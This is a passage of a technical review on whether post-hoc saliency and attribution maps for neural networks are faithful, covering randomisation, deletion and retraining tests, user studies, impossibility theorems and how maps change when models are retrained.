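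Binder and colleagues also showed that random weights can leave much of a network's behaviour intact. ResNets have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the layer's output. When they randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the new logits still correlated strongly with the old ones, so a faithful map should have stayed similar. Networks without skip connections have a milder form of the problem. As long as the lower layers are intact, the regions that activate them most will probably still dominate the output. For example, if one of two equally large groups of units is ten times as active as the other and random weights give it a positive total, their formula gives the other group only about a 3% chance of a larger total.

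They had noticed that the test contradicted another common one. They blurred the regions each map ranked highest in 1,000 ImageNet pictures and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, input times gradient and integrated gradients, nearly the reverse of the ranking from the random-weights test.

Neither critique disputes that a map should depend on the model it explains. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test to decide whether randomisation has any effect on a map, not to rank the methods that pass. The 2018 failures still matter for that narrower use. If guided backpropagation gives the same map for a trained and a random ImageNet classifier, that map cannot help anyone debug the classifier, even if the method works on espresso and baboon pairs. Passing the test proves much less, and Sarpong and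 Commey call the checks necessary but not sufficient.

Researchers still use the test, with adjustments. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists a 2024 version that averages the results over noisy copies of the input to make them more stable. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduces SplitLRP, a relative of LRP, and reports that its maps hardly changed when the last three layers of VGG16 were randomized, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. The paper treats this as a complementary diagnostic, citing the test's shortcomings.

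The choice of similarity measure can still reverse the conclusion of a randomisation test. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image transformer that produces its own map of important patches. After complete randomisation, the map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which suggests that almost nothing had changed. But the top 10% of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps with no negative values tend to have a high cosine similarity whatever they highlight, so the overlap is the better measure here.

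### Heat where the network cannot look

Grad-CAM passed both tests in 2018, but it also highlighted the dead strip in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' experiment, described in the first section. So a map that changes with the model's weights can still highlight pixels that don't affect the output.

The error score is the square root of the summed squared heat in the strip, divided by the same quantity for the whole picture and multiplied by 100. The strip covers 24% of the picture, so a map with even heat, which carries no information, would score about 49. Grad-CAM's score of 22.7 on the spliced pictures means that roughly 5% of the squared heat fell in the strip. EigenCAM's averages were above 50, worse than the even map's score.

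Methods that don't use gradients make the same error. Score-CAM scored 19.9 and 18.5, and AblationCAM, which switches off one feature map at a time and records the change in output, scored 21.0 and 20.8. The error also occurs without training. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, in a small network with random weights and a dead zone, Grad-CAM's expected heat in that zone is positive once the network has more than 20 filters.

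### Deletion and insertion scores

Researchers can build a test network that ignores a known strip of the picture, but they do not know which pixels an ordinary network uses. They usually test a map for an ordinary network by hiding or revealing parts of the picture in the order the map ranks them. A deletion test starts from the full picture, covers the highest-ranked parts first, and records the probability of the class after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and lower is better. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred picture and reveals the highest-ranked parts first, so a higher area is better.

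For example, a network might classify a picture cut into four patches with a probability of 0.9. If covering the patches one by one in one map's order lowers the probability to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the area is 0.275. If another map's order gives 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, the area is 0.70, so the first map was better at finding patches the network relies on.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Kanamugire and Djoumessi, 2026) applied both tests to networks that detect malaria in pictures of single blood cells. The researchers divided each of 100 pictures into 196 patches and compared the maps with random orderings of the patches. Grad-CAM, Score-CAM, integrated gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP all beat the random orderings on all three convolutional networks. This is good evidence that the maps contain some information about the model, though a random ordering is easy to beat.

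Insertion and deletion scores do not always favour the same method. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues tested 11 methods on ImageNet pictures. On ViT-Base, an image transformer, Grad-CAM had a high insertion score of 0.525. But its deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.138, about twice the 0.068 of a variant of integrated gradients. Revealing Grad-CAM's broad highlighted patches restores the object quickly, but the patches also include a lot of background.

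Both tests have a basic weakness because a photograph with grey holes is unlike anything in the network's training data. The probability may drop because the evidence is gone or because the holes disrupt the network, and the score cannot distinguish between these causes. A researcher could also search directly for the deletion order that damages the prediction most. That order would score best on the test, but it may describe how to break the network rather than how the network normally works.

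### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", in 2019 to deal with the problem of unfamiliar pictures. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute a map for every picture in the dataset, including the training pictures.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels in each picture, for example 90%, with a neutral value.
3. Train a new network on the damaged pictures.
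4. Measure its accuracy on damaged test pictures.

The new network was trained on images with holes, so the holes are no longer unfamiliar to it. If the maps found the useful pixels, removing them should lower its accuracy much more than removing random pixels. Hooker and colleagues found that many popular methods did no better than random, though there were exceptions. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), which studies networks trained to produce masks, reports that accuracy fell steeply when pixels were removed according to its maps.

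Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, repeated ROAR on three small datasets. With 90% of the pixels removed, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all did worse than random removal. But they attribute much of this failure to the test. ROAR requires a map to find every pixel that any network could use, whereas a saliency map is meant to find the pixels that one network did use. If a classifier recognises cars by their wheels and ignores their headlights, a correct map marks the wheels. ROAR removes them, the new network learns to use the headlights, and its high accuracy counts against the map.

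Negative scores cause another distortion. Suppose wheels are evidence for "car" and, more weakly, for "truck". In pictures of cars, wheels get high positive scores, so ROAR removes them. In pictures of trucks, they may get negative scores because they point more strongly to "car", so ROAR leaves them in. After the removal, only trucks have wheels, so wheels perfectly identify trucks. This is more likely when explaining the probability instead of the logit, because a feature can raise the logit for "truck" but lower the probability of "truck" by raising other logits more.

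Cai and colleagues suggest keeping the highest-ranked pixels and removing the rest, so that a good map leads to high accuracy. In one example with integrated gradients, accuracy was more than 20% higher than with ROAR, although the two sets of damaged pictures looked similar. When they removed pixels by the size of their scores, ignoring sign, accuracy fell to 6% below that of random removal. Both results suggest that integrated gradients had found relevant pixels and that ROAR's results did not reflect this.

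They also replaced full retraining with retraining only the network's last layer, on 10% of the data and for 10% of the usual training time, which is about 100 times faster. With this change, integrated gradients did better than the plain gradient and SmoothGrad on all three small datasets. Cai and colleagues count this in favour of their test because it matches what the theory behind integrated gradients predicts. That argument is partly circular, because the test is meant to check whether the theory holds in practice. Integrated gradients may also have had an advantage, because the test replaced removed pixels with that method's own baseline value.

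In the new test, however, integrated gradients was hardly better than a random order on Swin-T, another image transformer. Cai and colleagues offer two possible reasons. One is a long stretch of saturation between the baseline and the picture. The other is cancellation, as in the function (x₁ − x₂)². On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the two inputs are always equal, so the gradient is always 0 and both inputs score 0, even though changing either one alone would change the output. Adding noise to the path restored much of the performance.

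### Different methods, different maps

Two methods can give different maps for the same prediction and both be correct, because they compute different quantities, as integrated gradients and the Shapley value did for min(x₁, x₂). Users rarely choose a method based on what it computes, but their choice can determine what they see.

Kanamugire and Djoumessi compared Grad-CAM with Score-CAM on infected blood cells. The two methods are closely related, but their maps differed over large connected areas, mainly inside the parasite with the ResNet-18 network and near the parasite's outer edge with EfficientNet-B0. Integrated gradients and SHAP differed in scattered single pixels, which are harder to interpret. *qZACH-ViT* reports a similar disagreement on a retinal scan, where gradient and occlusion maps concentrated on a narrow strip low in the image while Grad-CAM and the model's own map were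 diffuse.

Benchmarks have not settled which method to trust. Kowsar and colleagues ranked their 11 methods on six measures, across ImageNet and ten medical image collections. SmoothGrad came first on ResNet-50 but near the bottom on ViT-Base, where Grad-CAM led. Occlusion led on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, even though CLIP's image network has the same architecture as ViT-Base. Ranks also varied with the type of image. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's rank averaged 2.67 for ImageNet and 7.78 for CT scans. These ranks combine measures of faithfulness and stability that often conflict, so a different weighting could produce a different winner.

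People can also deliberately alter a map without changing the prediction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues report that earlier researchers did this by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice, and that others fine-tuned a model to make its Grad-CAM maps unreliable. An auditor who receives only a company's heat maps therefore cannot treat them as proof of how its model works.

### Do maps help people find faults?

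An imperfect map could still be useful, for example if it showed a developer that a bird classifier was relying on the sky. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues built this fault into a network by pasting every bird in the training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network then classified 97% of empty backgrounds as "bird" or "dog" scenes, so it had clearly learned to use the backgrounds.

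Most of the maps showed what the model had learned. The researchers compared maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that had all its heat on the background. Thirteen methods had a structural similarity (SSIM) between 0.44 and 0.70, while a random map would score almost 0. The other two, both variants of SmoothGrad, scored 0.06 and 0.08.

The maps were much less help in detecting wrong labels. The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels and compared each mislabelled picture's map with the map from a network that had seen the correct label. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the maps gave little sign of the error. They also gave Fashion MNIST pictures to networks trained on quite different data. Many of the resulting maps looked similar to those from a network trained on Fashion MNIST, although for most methods the rank correlation was close to 0.

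Then 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs, the model's predictions and the maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. The median for a sound model was 4 with gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad maps and 3 with integrated gradients. For the model that relied on backgrounds, the medians were 2, 2 and 3 respectively, but some participants still recommended it. They rejected models with wrong labels or random top layers more firmly, mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong. Most people can recognise a mistaken dog breed, so the study does not show how they would use maps when they cannot check the predictions themselves.

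Those testers saw maps of pictures that contained the misleading background. But a developer may not know what to look for, or may have no test picture that includes it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this harder case using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added one of three false clues to pictures of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the same clue to pictures of other classes made it predict that single class more than 85% of the time.

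When hand X-rays contained the tag, maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.65 to 0.67 with an ideal map of the tag, and maps from guided backpropagation reached 0.81. Someone who already suspected a visible clue could therefore use the maps to confirm it. But none of the methods reliably revealed a blurred background.

The maps also raised false alarms. When the researchers added the tag to X-rays and tested a sound model that ignored it, the maps still had an SSIM of 0.46 to 0.61 with the ideal map of the tag. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could easily conclude that the model relied on it.

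When the test pictures had no tag, the maps from the faulty and sound models had an SSIM of 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. The researchers' rule of thumb is that values below 0.4 mean weak similarity, so the fault changed the maps for those three methods. But a developer who has only the faulty model can't make this comparison, and nothing in that model's maps indicates a missing tag.

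In the same study, 200 people rated dog classifiers for deployment on the same scale of 1 to 5. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Some participants received a warning about possible false clues and others did not. Besides SmoothGrad and TCAV, the study included influence functions, which list the training pictures that most affected a prediction. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
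|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, which is the middle of the scale rather than a rejection. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the model. TCAV had an advantage here because it can test a named clue directly, but it failed to detect the blur even when the researchers tested for it by name.

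### Medical pictures and damaged pictures

In radiology, researchers often check whether a saliency map highlights the area that a specialist would mark as diseased. Kowsar and colleagues cite studies that found medical saliency maps noisy or anatomically incoherent. Although chest X-rays are an obvious place to test this, Kowsar and colleagues excluded both of the chest X-ray collections available to them from their benchmark because severe class imbalance made the results hard to interpret.

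When the heat does not match the disease, the map may be wrong, or it may correctly show that the model uses something else, such as a hospital tag. A match is also ambiguous, as the heat on the animals in the dead strip showed. Comparing maps with a radiologist's markings therefore measures how well the maps locate disease, which is useful, but it cannot establish how the model reached its diagnosis.

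Kanamugire and Djoumessi tested Grad-CAM on poor-quality pictures, which are common in clinics with cheap microscopes. They added random noise, black and white specks or blur to blood cell pictures and computed the rank correlation between the Grad-CAM maps before and after. The correlation stayed above 0.9 under mild damage. With moderate random noise it fell for every network except ResNet-18, and with severe noise the highlighted area moved well away from its place in the clean picture. Blur did much less harm, probably because it preserves the parasite's overall shape.

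Kanamugire and Djoumessi warn that a doctor could receive a correct prediction with a misleading map and have no way of noticing. Their measurements support this only in part. A low correlation shows that the map has changed, but the network may also have started to use different evidence, and a faithful map should then change too. Under the heaviest noise, EfficientNet-B0 was right only about half the time in a two-way choice, so there was little sound reasoning left to explain. Moderate noise is more worrying, because predictions were often still right. The networks' confidence fell before their accuracy did, so the researchers recommend sending a case to a person when confidence is low or the picture is visibly damaged, rather than relying on the map as a second check.

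## Can an explanation made after training be guaranteed faithful?

Better methods might avoid the experimental failures described in the previous section, but Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that every explanation made after training must be unfaithful somewhere. If a simple explanation matched a complex model on every input, people could make predictions with the explanation and discard the model. So if they still need the complex model, the explanation must differ from it somewhere.

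### Explanations that copy the model

Rudin defines an explanation as a second model that is meant to reproduce most of the first model's behaviour, such as a short list of rules fitted to a neural network's loan decisions. If the rules agree with the network on 90% of applicants, they get its decisions wrong for the other 10%, and Rudin concludes that nobody can trust the rules or the network. The argument works for explanations of this kind.

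Anyone who can run both models can find the applicants on whom they disagree, but it is harder to find out whether the models agree for the same reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores. Their model depended on race even after they had accounted for age and criminal history, and they accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But COMPAS appears to be non-linear. A linear model cannot reproduce a curved effect of age, so it may compensate by using race, which is correlated with age in these data. The linear model could therefore use race to predict the scores fairly well even if COMPAS ignores it.

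The argument does not cover explanations that are not meant to copy the model. "Covering the wheels lowers the car logit from 9 to 4" can be entirely true even though nobody could use it to classify pictures. Rudin separately objects that such statements leave out too much. A saliency map may show where the evidence is but not how the network uses it. In one of her examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same for a single photograph of a dog, which makes them uninformative but not false.

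### Exact gradients and larger changes

A gradient is an exact fact about the model, so Rudin's argument does not make it wrong. It can still mislead someone who wants to know the effect of a larger change. Take two functions:

g(x) = x and h(x) = ReLU(x − 1).

At x = 2, g and h both have a gradient of 1. Lowering x to 1.9 lowers both outputs by 0.1, as the gradient predicts. But lowering x to 0 takes g from 2 to 0 and h only from 1 to 0, because h is flat below x = 1. Multiplying the gradient by the distance of 2 predicts a drop of 2 for both functions, which is correct for g but twice the actual drop for h, and the gradient at x = 2 can't reveal this difference.

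Integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 gives 2 for g and 1 for h, which is exactly the effect of setting x to 0. However, it loses the information that the plain gradient had. Two more functions show this:

| Function | Output at x = 2 | Gradient at x = 2 | Integrated gradients from baseline 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g(x) = x | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| h(x) = ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| k(x) = 3x − 4·ReLU(x − 1) | 2 | −1 | 2 |
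| m(x) = 4 − x | 2 | −1 | −2 |

The functions g and k both score 2, but raising x slightly raises g and lowers k. The functions k and m are identical for every x above 1, yet their scores have opposite signs because they differ near the baseline. A positive score therefore does not tell a loan applicant whether a slightly higher income would help.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that such pairs exist for every method that is both complete and linear. A complete method's scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, every input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

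The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output behaves when one input moves within a set distance of its present value, for instance whether the output rises or falls. It rests on two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range the user is asking about. A black image usually does.
- The model could be any member of a rich class. Whatever the behaviour near the present value, the class must include models that behave this way nearby and follow any simple piecewise linear function further away. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

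Under these assumptions, any rule for choosing between two behaviours from the score alone satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Here sensitivity is the rule's success rate when one behaviour is present, and specificity is its success rate when the other is. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit. For any score and any local behaviour, the proof constructs a model that has both, much as k combines the score of g with the slope of m.

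Both rates in the theorem are for the worst model in the class, so a rule that worked on nearly every network people train would still fail. Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance. For the family of functions axⁿ − x, with *a* drawn at random and a suitable baseline, the sign of the score disagrees with the slope between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, and SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. The image experiments are less informative than they sound, because they tested the effect of changing a single pixel by up to 10% of its range, and few people use a heat map to find that out. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did no better on those images.

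The theorem covers only methods that are both complete and linear. For small enough changes, the plain gradient always distinguishes an input that affects the output from one that doesn't. The theorem also does not apply when the user knows the model is linear, since most attribution methods then recover its behaviour correctly.

A user can also skip the scores and run the model repeatedly. Bilodeau and colleagues show that *n* random trials of one input detect a real effect with probability

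1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. In this formula, δ is how far the input may move, ε is the smallest change in output that counts, and L is the steepest slope the model can have. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five trials detect the effect 92% of the time. For ten inputs that can all change together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 trials. The number grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so nobody can search every possible change to a photograph this way. Checking one named change, such as removing a hospital tag from an X-ray, takes only two forward passes.

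In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved a different limit, which concerns retraining. When inputs are correlated, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders, so no method can rank every input, match each model, and give the same ranking for all the models. They checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language.

### Explanations that come with a proof

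Some post-hoc explanations have a guarantee. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes explanations each made of pixels that are sufficient for the prediction. As long as these pixels keep their values, the predicted class stays the same, however the other pixels change within a fixed radius. To find these pixels, a program starts with every pixel held at its value and tries to release them one at a time. At each step it calls a verifier, software that can prove statements about a network's output over a whole range of inputs. If the verifier proves that the class cannot change, the pixel stays free. The program stops when it cannot release any more pixels.

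This leaves the network unchanged and produces a statement that is provably true of it, so post-hoc explanations can be correct. But the statement holds only within the chosen radius, and it does not describe how the network uses the pixels. There may also be several equally correct explanations. In the earlier example with two redundant inputs, either one alone is sufficient, and which one the program reports depends on the order in which it tries them.

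These guarantees can take an enormous amount of computation. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proved that finding the smallest sufficient set is easy for a linear classifier but NP-hard for a decision tree, so no known method is fast in every case. It is harder still for ReLU networks, and *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) shows that even getting reasonably close to the smallest set is intractable. Counting how many inputs a model would accept once some features are fixed is easy for a decision tree, but as hard for a linear classifier as for a network. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, relaxed the guarantee so that it only has to hold with a chosen probability. Explaining one prediction remained NP-hard, but they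 could efficiently find a set of features that is sufficient on average over a fixed dataset, even for neural networks. All of these results describe the worst case, so a particular picture may be quick to explain. *FAME* (2026) uses approximations to produce the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet on the 32 by 32 pixel photographs of CIFAR-10, which is still a much smaller problem than explaining a ResNet-50 on full-sized photographs.

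### Agreement and validity

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, divide faithfulness into two conditions that developers can check. They work at Guide Labs, which builds interpretable language models, so they have a commercial interest in showing that post-hoc methods fall short. Their definition can still be used to test either approach. It requires people to state in advance which changes to the input or the model's internal values they care about, and how much error they will accept.

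The first condition is agreement, which means that the scores must predict the effect of each change:

|actual change in the logit − predicted change| ≤ ξ,

where ξ is the accepted error. The other is validity, which means that the model's training must have included the altered inputs, or otherwise prepared the model for them.

Gradients can fail agreement. For h at x = 2, setting x to 0 gives an error of 1, while any change that keeps x at 1 or above gives an error of 0. A gradient can be faithful for some changes and not for others, and the user of a deep network usually does not know which, because ordinary training does not make the network behave linearly over the distances people care about.

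Occlusion satisfies agreement when the user hides one patch, because the score is the measured change. Agreement can fail when the user hides two patches with redundant evidence, because each scores 0 when hidden alone. Validity is more often the problem, because the network may be reacting to an unfamiliar grey square, as in deletion tests. The score, like the gradient, is then correct about the model, but people mistake what it measures. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that researchers should report them with the map.

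Training can solve part of the validity problem. Some language models learn by filling in words that a mask token has replaced, so they have been trained on inputs with masked words. Guide Labs trained its model Steerling-8B this way, and it explains the model's use of input words with integrated gradients, using the mask as the baseline. Filling in masked words trains a model only on the two ends of the path from the mask to the word, not on the numerical blends in between, although Madsen and colleagues describe the path as one the model was trained on. The impossibility theorem also covers integrated gradients with any baseline outside the range in question, even if the model was trained on that baseline.

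Neither condition requires the explanation to be part of the model's computation. If a model's training included masked inputs, someone can mask a word after training and report the change in the logit, and this explanation meets both conditions for that change. But the guarantee depends on how the developers trained the model. If they trained an image classifier without masked pictures, they would have to train it further to get the same guarantee, and would then be explaining a different model.

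### The case for changing the model instead

In *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Is Not Post-Hoc Explanations*, Swamy, Frej and Käser (2025) argue that developers should build interpretable networks instead of explaining opaque ones. They argue that people in fields such as medicine and education need explanations that are fast, accurate, easy to understand, consistent across similar cases and useful for deciding what to do. They think post-hoc methods do not meet these needs.

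Their criticism fits some methods better than others. They reserve the term "post-hoc" for methods such as LIME and SHAP, and put Grad-CAM in a separate category because it uses the model's gradients. Their complaint that explanations often take tens of minutes does not apply to Grad-CAM, which takes a fraction of a second. Their point about accuracy is more fundamental, because an interpretable design could remove the need to compare an explanation with a known correct one.

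InterpretCC, one of the designs Swamy and colleagues propose, selects a few groups of input features for each case and passes only those to smaller networks that make the prediction. They say this guarantees with 100% certainty that the explanation is accurate. The guarantee is strong for the smaller networks, which cannot use features they never receive. But the layer that selects the groups must process the input first, so a feature it leaves out may still have affected the selection. Rudin's complaint about saliency maps also applies here, because the smaller networks are opaque and people can see which features the model used but not how it used them. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations do not always help people act. In a breast cancer task, for example, the model selects groups of cell nucleus measurements, which a patient cannot change.

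### Imperfect explanations in science

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) accepts that post-hoc explanations are approximations but denies that this makes them useless. Scientists regularly learn from simplified models they know are false in some respects. Oh argues that they can use explanations of neural networks in the same way, provided they state each explanation's limits and test what it suggests against the world. He replies to Rudin that an interpretable model is also only an approximation, though of the world rather than of another model.

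The comparison leaves out an additional source of error in post-hoc explanations. A scientist using an interpretable model has to worry about how well the model matches the world, but one relying on a post-hoc explanation also has to worry about how well the explanation matches the model. Oh's argument shows that an approximate explanation can be worth having, but it does not remove this additional error.

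Oh's main example is a study by Klein and colleagues of pancreas tissue from people with and without type 2 diabetes. Research on the disease has concentrated on beta cells, which make insulin, but the network that best recognised diabetic tissue relied on other hormone-producing cells and on nerve structures. The maps also led the researchers to measure how far fat cells lay from the hormone-producing clusters. The fat cells were closer in diabetic patients, and the researchers tested this association statistically, accounting for age, sex and body mass index. An imperfect map was good enough here because it only had to suggest what to measure. Oh acknowledges that his case rests mainly on this one study and that he gives no measure of how accurate an explanation has to be.

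Two years later, Oh and Jin (2026) argued in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that an accurate model and even a perfectly faithful explanation of it do not together show how the world works. For example, one program might add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one by one, while another calculates 100 × 101 / 2. Both output 5,050, but a faithful description of either program would not reveal how a clerk who got the same total had done the sum.

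Their real example is a set of networks that detected a viral lung infection from chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted the markers that distinguish the left side of the body from the right. Swapping these markers between positive and negative images changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, which confirmed that the networks used them. The markers had predicted the diagnosis only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The maps were faithful, so they showed an auditor what the networks relied on, but they would have misled a scientist who took them as evidence about the disease.

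Oh and Jin conclude that post-hoc explanations can suggest hypotheses about the world when outside evidence supports them, but cannot establish how the world works. This narrows Oh's earlier defence but doesn't contradict it, since the diabetes researchers tested their hypothesis separately. Explanations from a model built to be interpretable cannot establish how the world works either. If its designers force the model to compute through causal steps they already believe in, a faithful explanation will show those steps only because the designers put them there.

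## What must be redone when the weights, the data or the architecture change?

When developers retrain a model, collect new data or replace the whole network, they may have to do up to three jobs for a post-hoc explanation: compute the maps again, adapt the method to the new network, and check again that the method works. Computing the maps takes only machine time, but adapting the method can take new research.

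| Change | Compute maps again? | Adapt the method? | Check the method again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New inputs, same model | Only for the new inputs | No | If the new inputs differ in kind from the old ones |
| New weights, same architecture | Yes | No, except for a trained explainer | Yes |
| New architecture | Yes | Depends on the method | Yes |

The next section covers the price of training an explainer again.

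### Equally good models with different maps

After retraining, the new maps may differ a lot from the old ones, even if the network is exactly as accurate as before.

The statistician Leo Breiman pointed out in 2001 that models can fit the same data equally well while relying on different inputs. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film by Akira Kurosawa that shows one crime from four perspectives, as *Can we Agree?* (2023) recounts. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) uses a definition from Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, under which the Rashomon set contains every model that is nearly as good as the best one:

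R(ε) = { f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }.

Here L(f) is the average loss of model *f* (the error measure that training reduces), f* is the best model of the same kind, and ε is a tolerance the user picks. If the best loss is 0.50 and ε is 0.01, every model with a loss up to 0.51 belongs to the set.

Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the training data. The models f = x₁ and g = x₂ then make identical predictions there, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both gradients are correct because the models use different inputs, and the models' predictions would differ on any new case in which x₁ and x₂ differ.

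Trained networks also show this effect. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) compared models of similar accuracy that predict credit risk from a German dataset. On average, two models shared fewer than two of their five most important features.

### Two hundred copies of a language model

In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) fine-tuned 200 language models for each of several tasks, changing only the random seed. The seed controlled the order of the training texts, the starting weights of the final layer, and which units were randomly switched off at each training step (dropout).

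The researchers kept only models whose accuracy did not differ significantly, and only texts that all these models labeled the same way. They computed an LRP map for each model and correlated it with the average map of the other models. A score of 1 would mean all the maps agreed, and unrelated maps would score about 0.

In the easiest task, every sentence had ten words, and one class contained "John" where the other contained "James". The 100 models compared were right on every test sentence, and their LRP maps agreed almost perfectly. Shuffling the words lowered the agreement slightly. So when only one word can decide the answer, changing the seed hardly affects LRP maps.

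The researchers then replaced "James" with a random word, so that the models could recognise the second class only by the absence of "John". Agreement for that class fell to about 0.7. An LRP map can score only words in the text, so it cannot mark a missing one. All the models had to rely on the same missing name, so at least part of this disagreement probably came from the explanation method rather than the models.

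Results differed more between two realistic tasks than between classes or word orders. In one task, the models sorted scientific abstracts into astrophysics and mathematics with 99.8% accuracy, and in the other, they sorted French press articles into information and opinion with about 96% accuracy. Loncour and colleagues suspect that the abstracts' more distinctive vocabulary explains the difference, but the texts also differed in length and language. All the models for a task started from the same pretrained language model, so maps would probably differ more between models trained from scratch.

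### A route planner with four seeds

In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) found much less agreement among networks that plan delivery routes for 50 customers, one stop at a time. Afifi trained six versions of the planner with four seeds each and used gradients to rank the stops by importance to each decision. Networks of the same version trained with different seeds agreed on the top-ranked stop in only 50 to 52% of cases. That is far better than chance with 50 customers, but a dispatcher who asked why a van was going somewhere would often get a different answer after retraining.

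Afifi's explanation is that many stops had similar scores, so a small change could reorder them. Integrated gradients and a related method, DeepLIFT, gave about the same level of agreement. Afifi does not say whether the paired models chose the same next stop, so some explanations may concern different decisions.

Agreement was higher, at 63 to 99%, on which type of constraint mattered most, such as time windows or vehicle capacity. Coarser summaries were also stable in image classifiers. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) compares how models rank image regions and reports that the resulting correlations stayed stable across random seeds for ResNet-50 and Inception v3.

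### Does a different map mean a different model?

LIME, RISE and SmoothGrad draw random samples, so they can give different maps for the same model. Before using one of these methods to compare two models, a user should run it twice on one of them. If those two maps differ as much as the maps of the two models, the comparison gives no evidence that the models differ.

The plain gradient, exact integrated gradients and occlusion depend only on the function a network computes, provided the user keeps the same baseline or covering patch. If one of these methods produces different maps for two networks on the same input, the networks compute different functions. The functions differ near the input for the gradient, and along the path from the baseline to the input for integrated gradients. Different LRP or Grad-CAM maps do not in general imply different functions, because their scores can also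 depend on a network's internal structure.

A change in ranking can also exaggerate a small difference. If one model gives two inputs scores of 0.31 and 0.30, and another gives them 0.30 and 0.31, the ranking reverses even though each score differs by only 0.01. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) found in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* that the choice of measure affects such comparisons.

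In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained several networks to imitate the same expert. Before comparing saliency maps, they used verification software to work out every situation each network could reach and what it would do there. Some networks behaved identically but had different saliency rankings. When the researchers changed the environment, combining such networks worked more reliably than using one alone. Combining them could only help if they no longer all acted alike, so the networks must have differed in ways that their behaviour in the original environment didn't show.

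A larger set of equally good models doesn't necessarily produce more varied maps. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks, varying the starting weights, the order of the data or dropout, one at a time. Varying the starting weights often produced fewer near-optimal models than the other two changes, but those models disagreed more in their predictions. On tabular data, they generally agreed least on which features were most important. On pictures, the three sources of randomness differed less. Developers who want to know how much their maps will change after retraining therefore have to measure it.

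They also have to repeat any test of faithfulness, because a gradient's error for larger changes depends on the weights.

### New data and stale explanations

Even a single-example difference in the training data can change a network's gradient map, as *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* found. More data seems to help. Apicella and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Poiret and colleagues in which explanations from equally good models became more stable as the training set grew.

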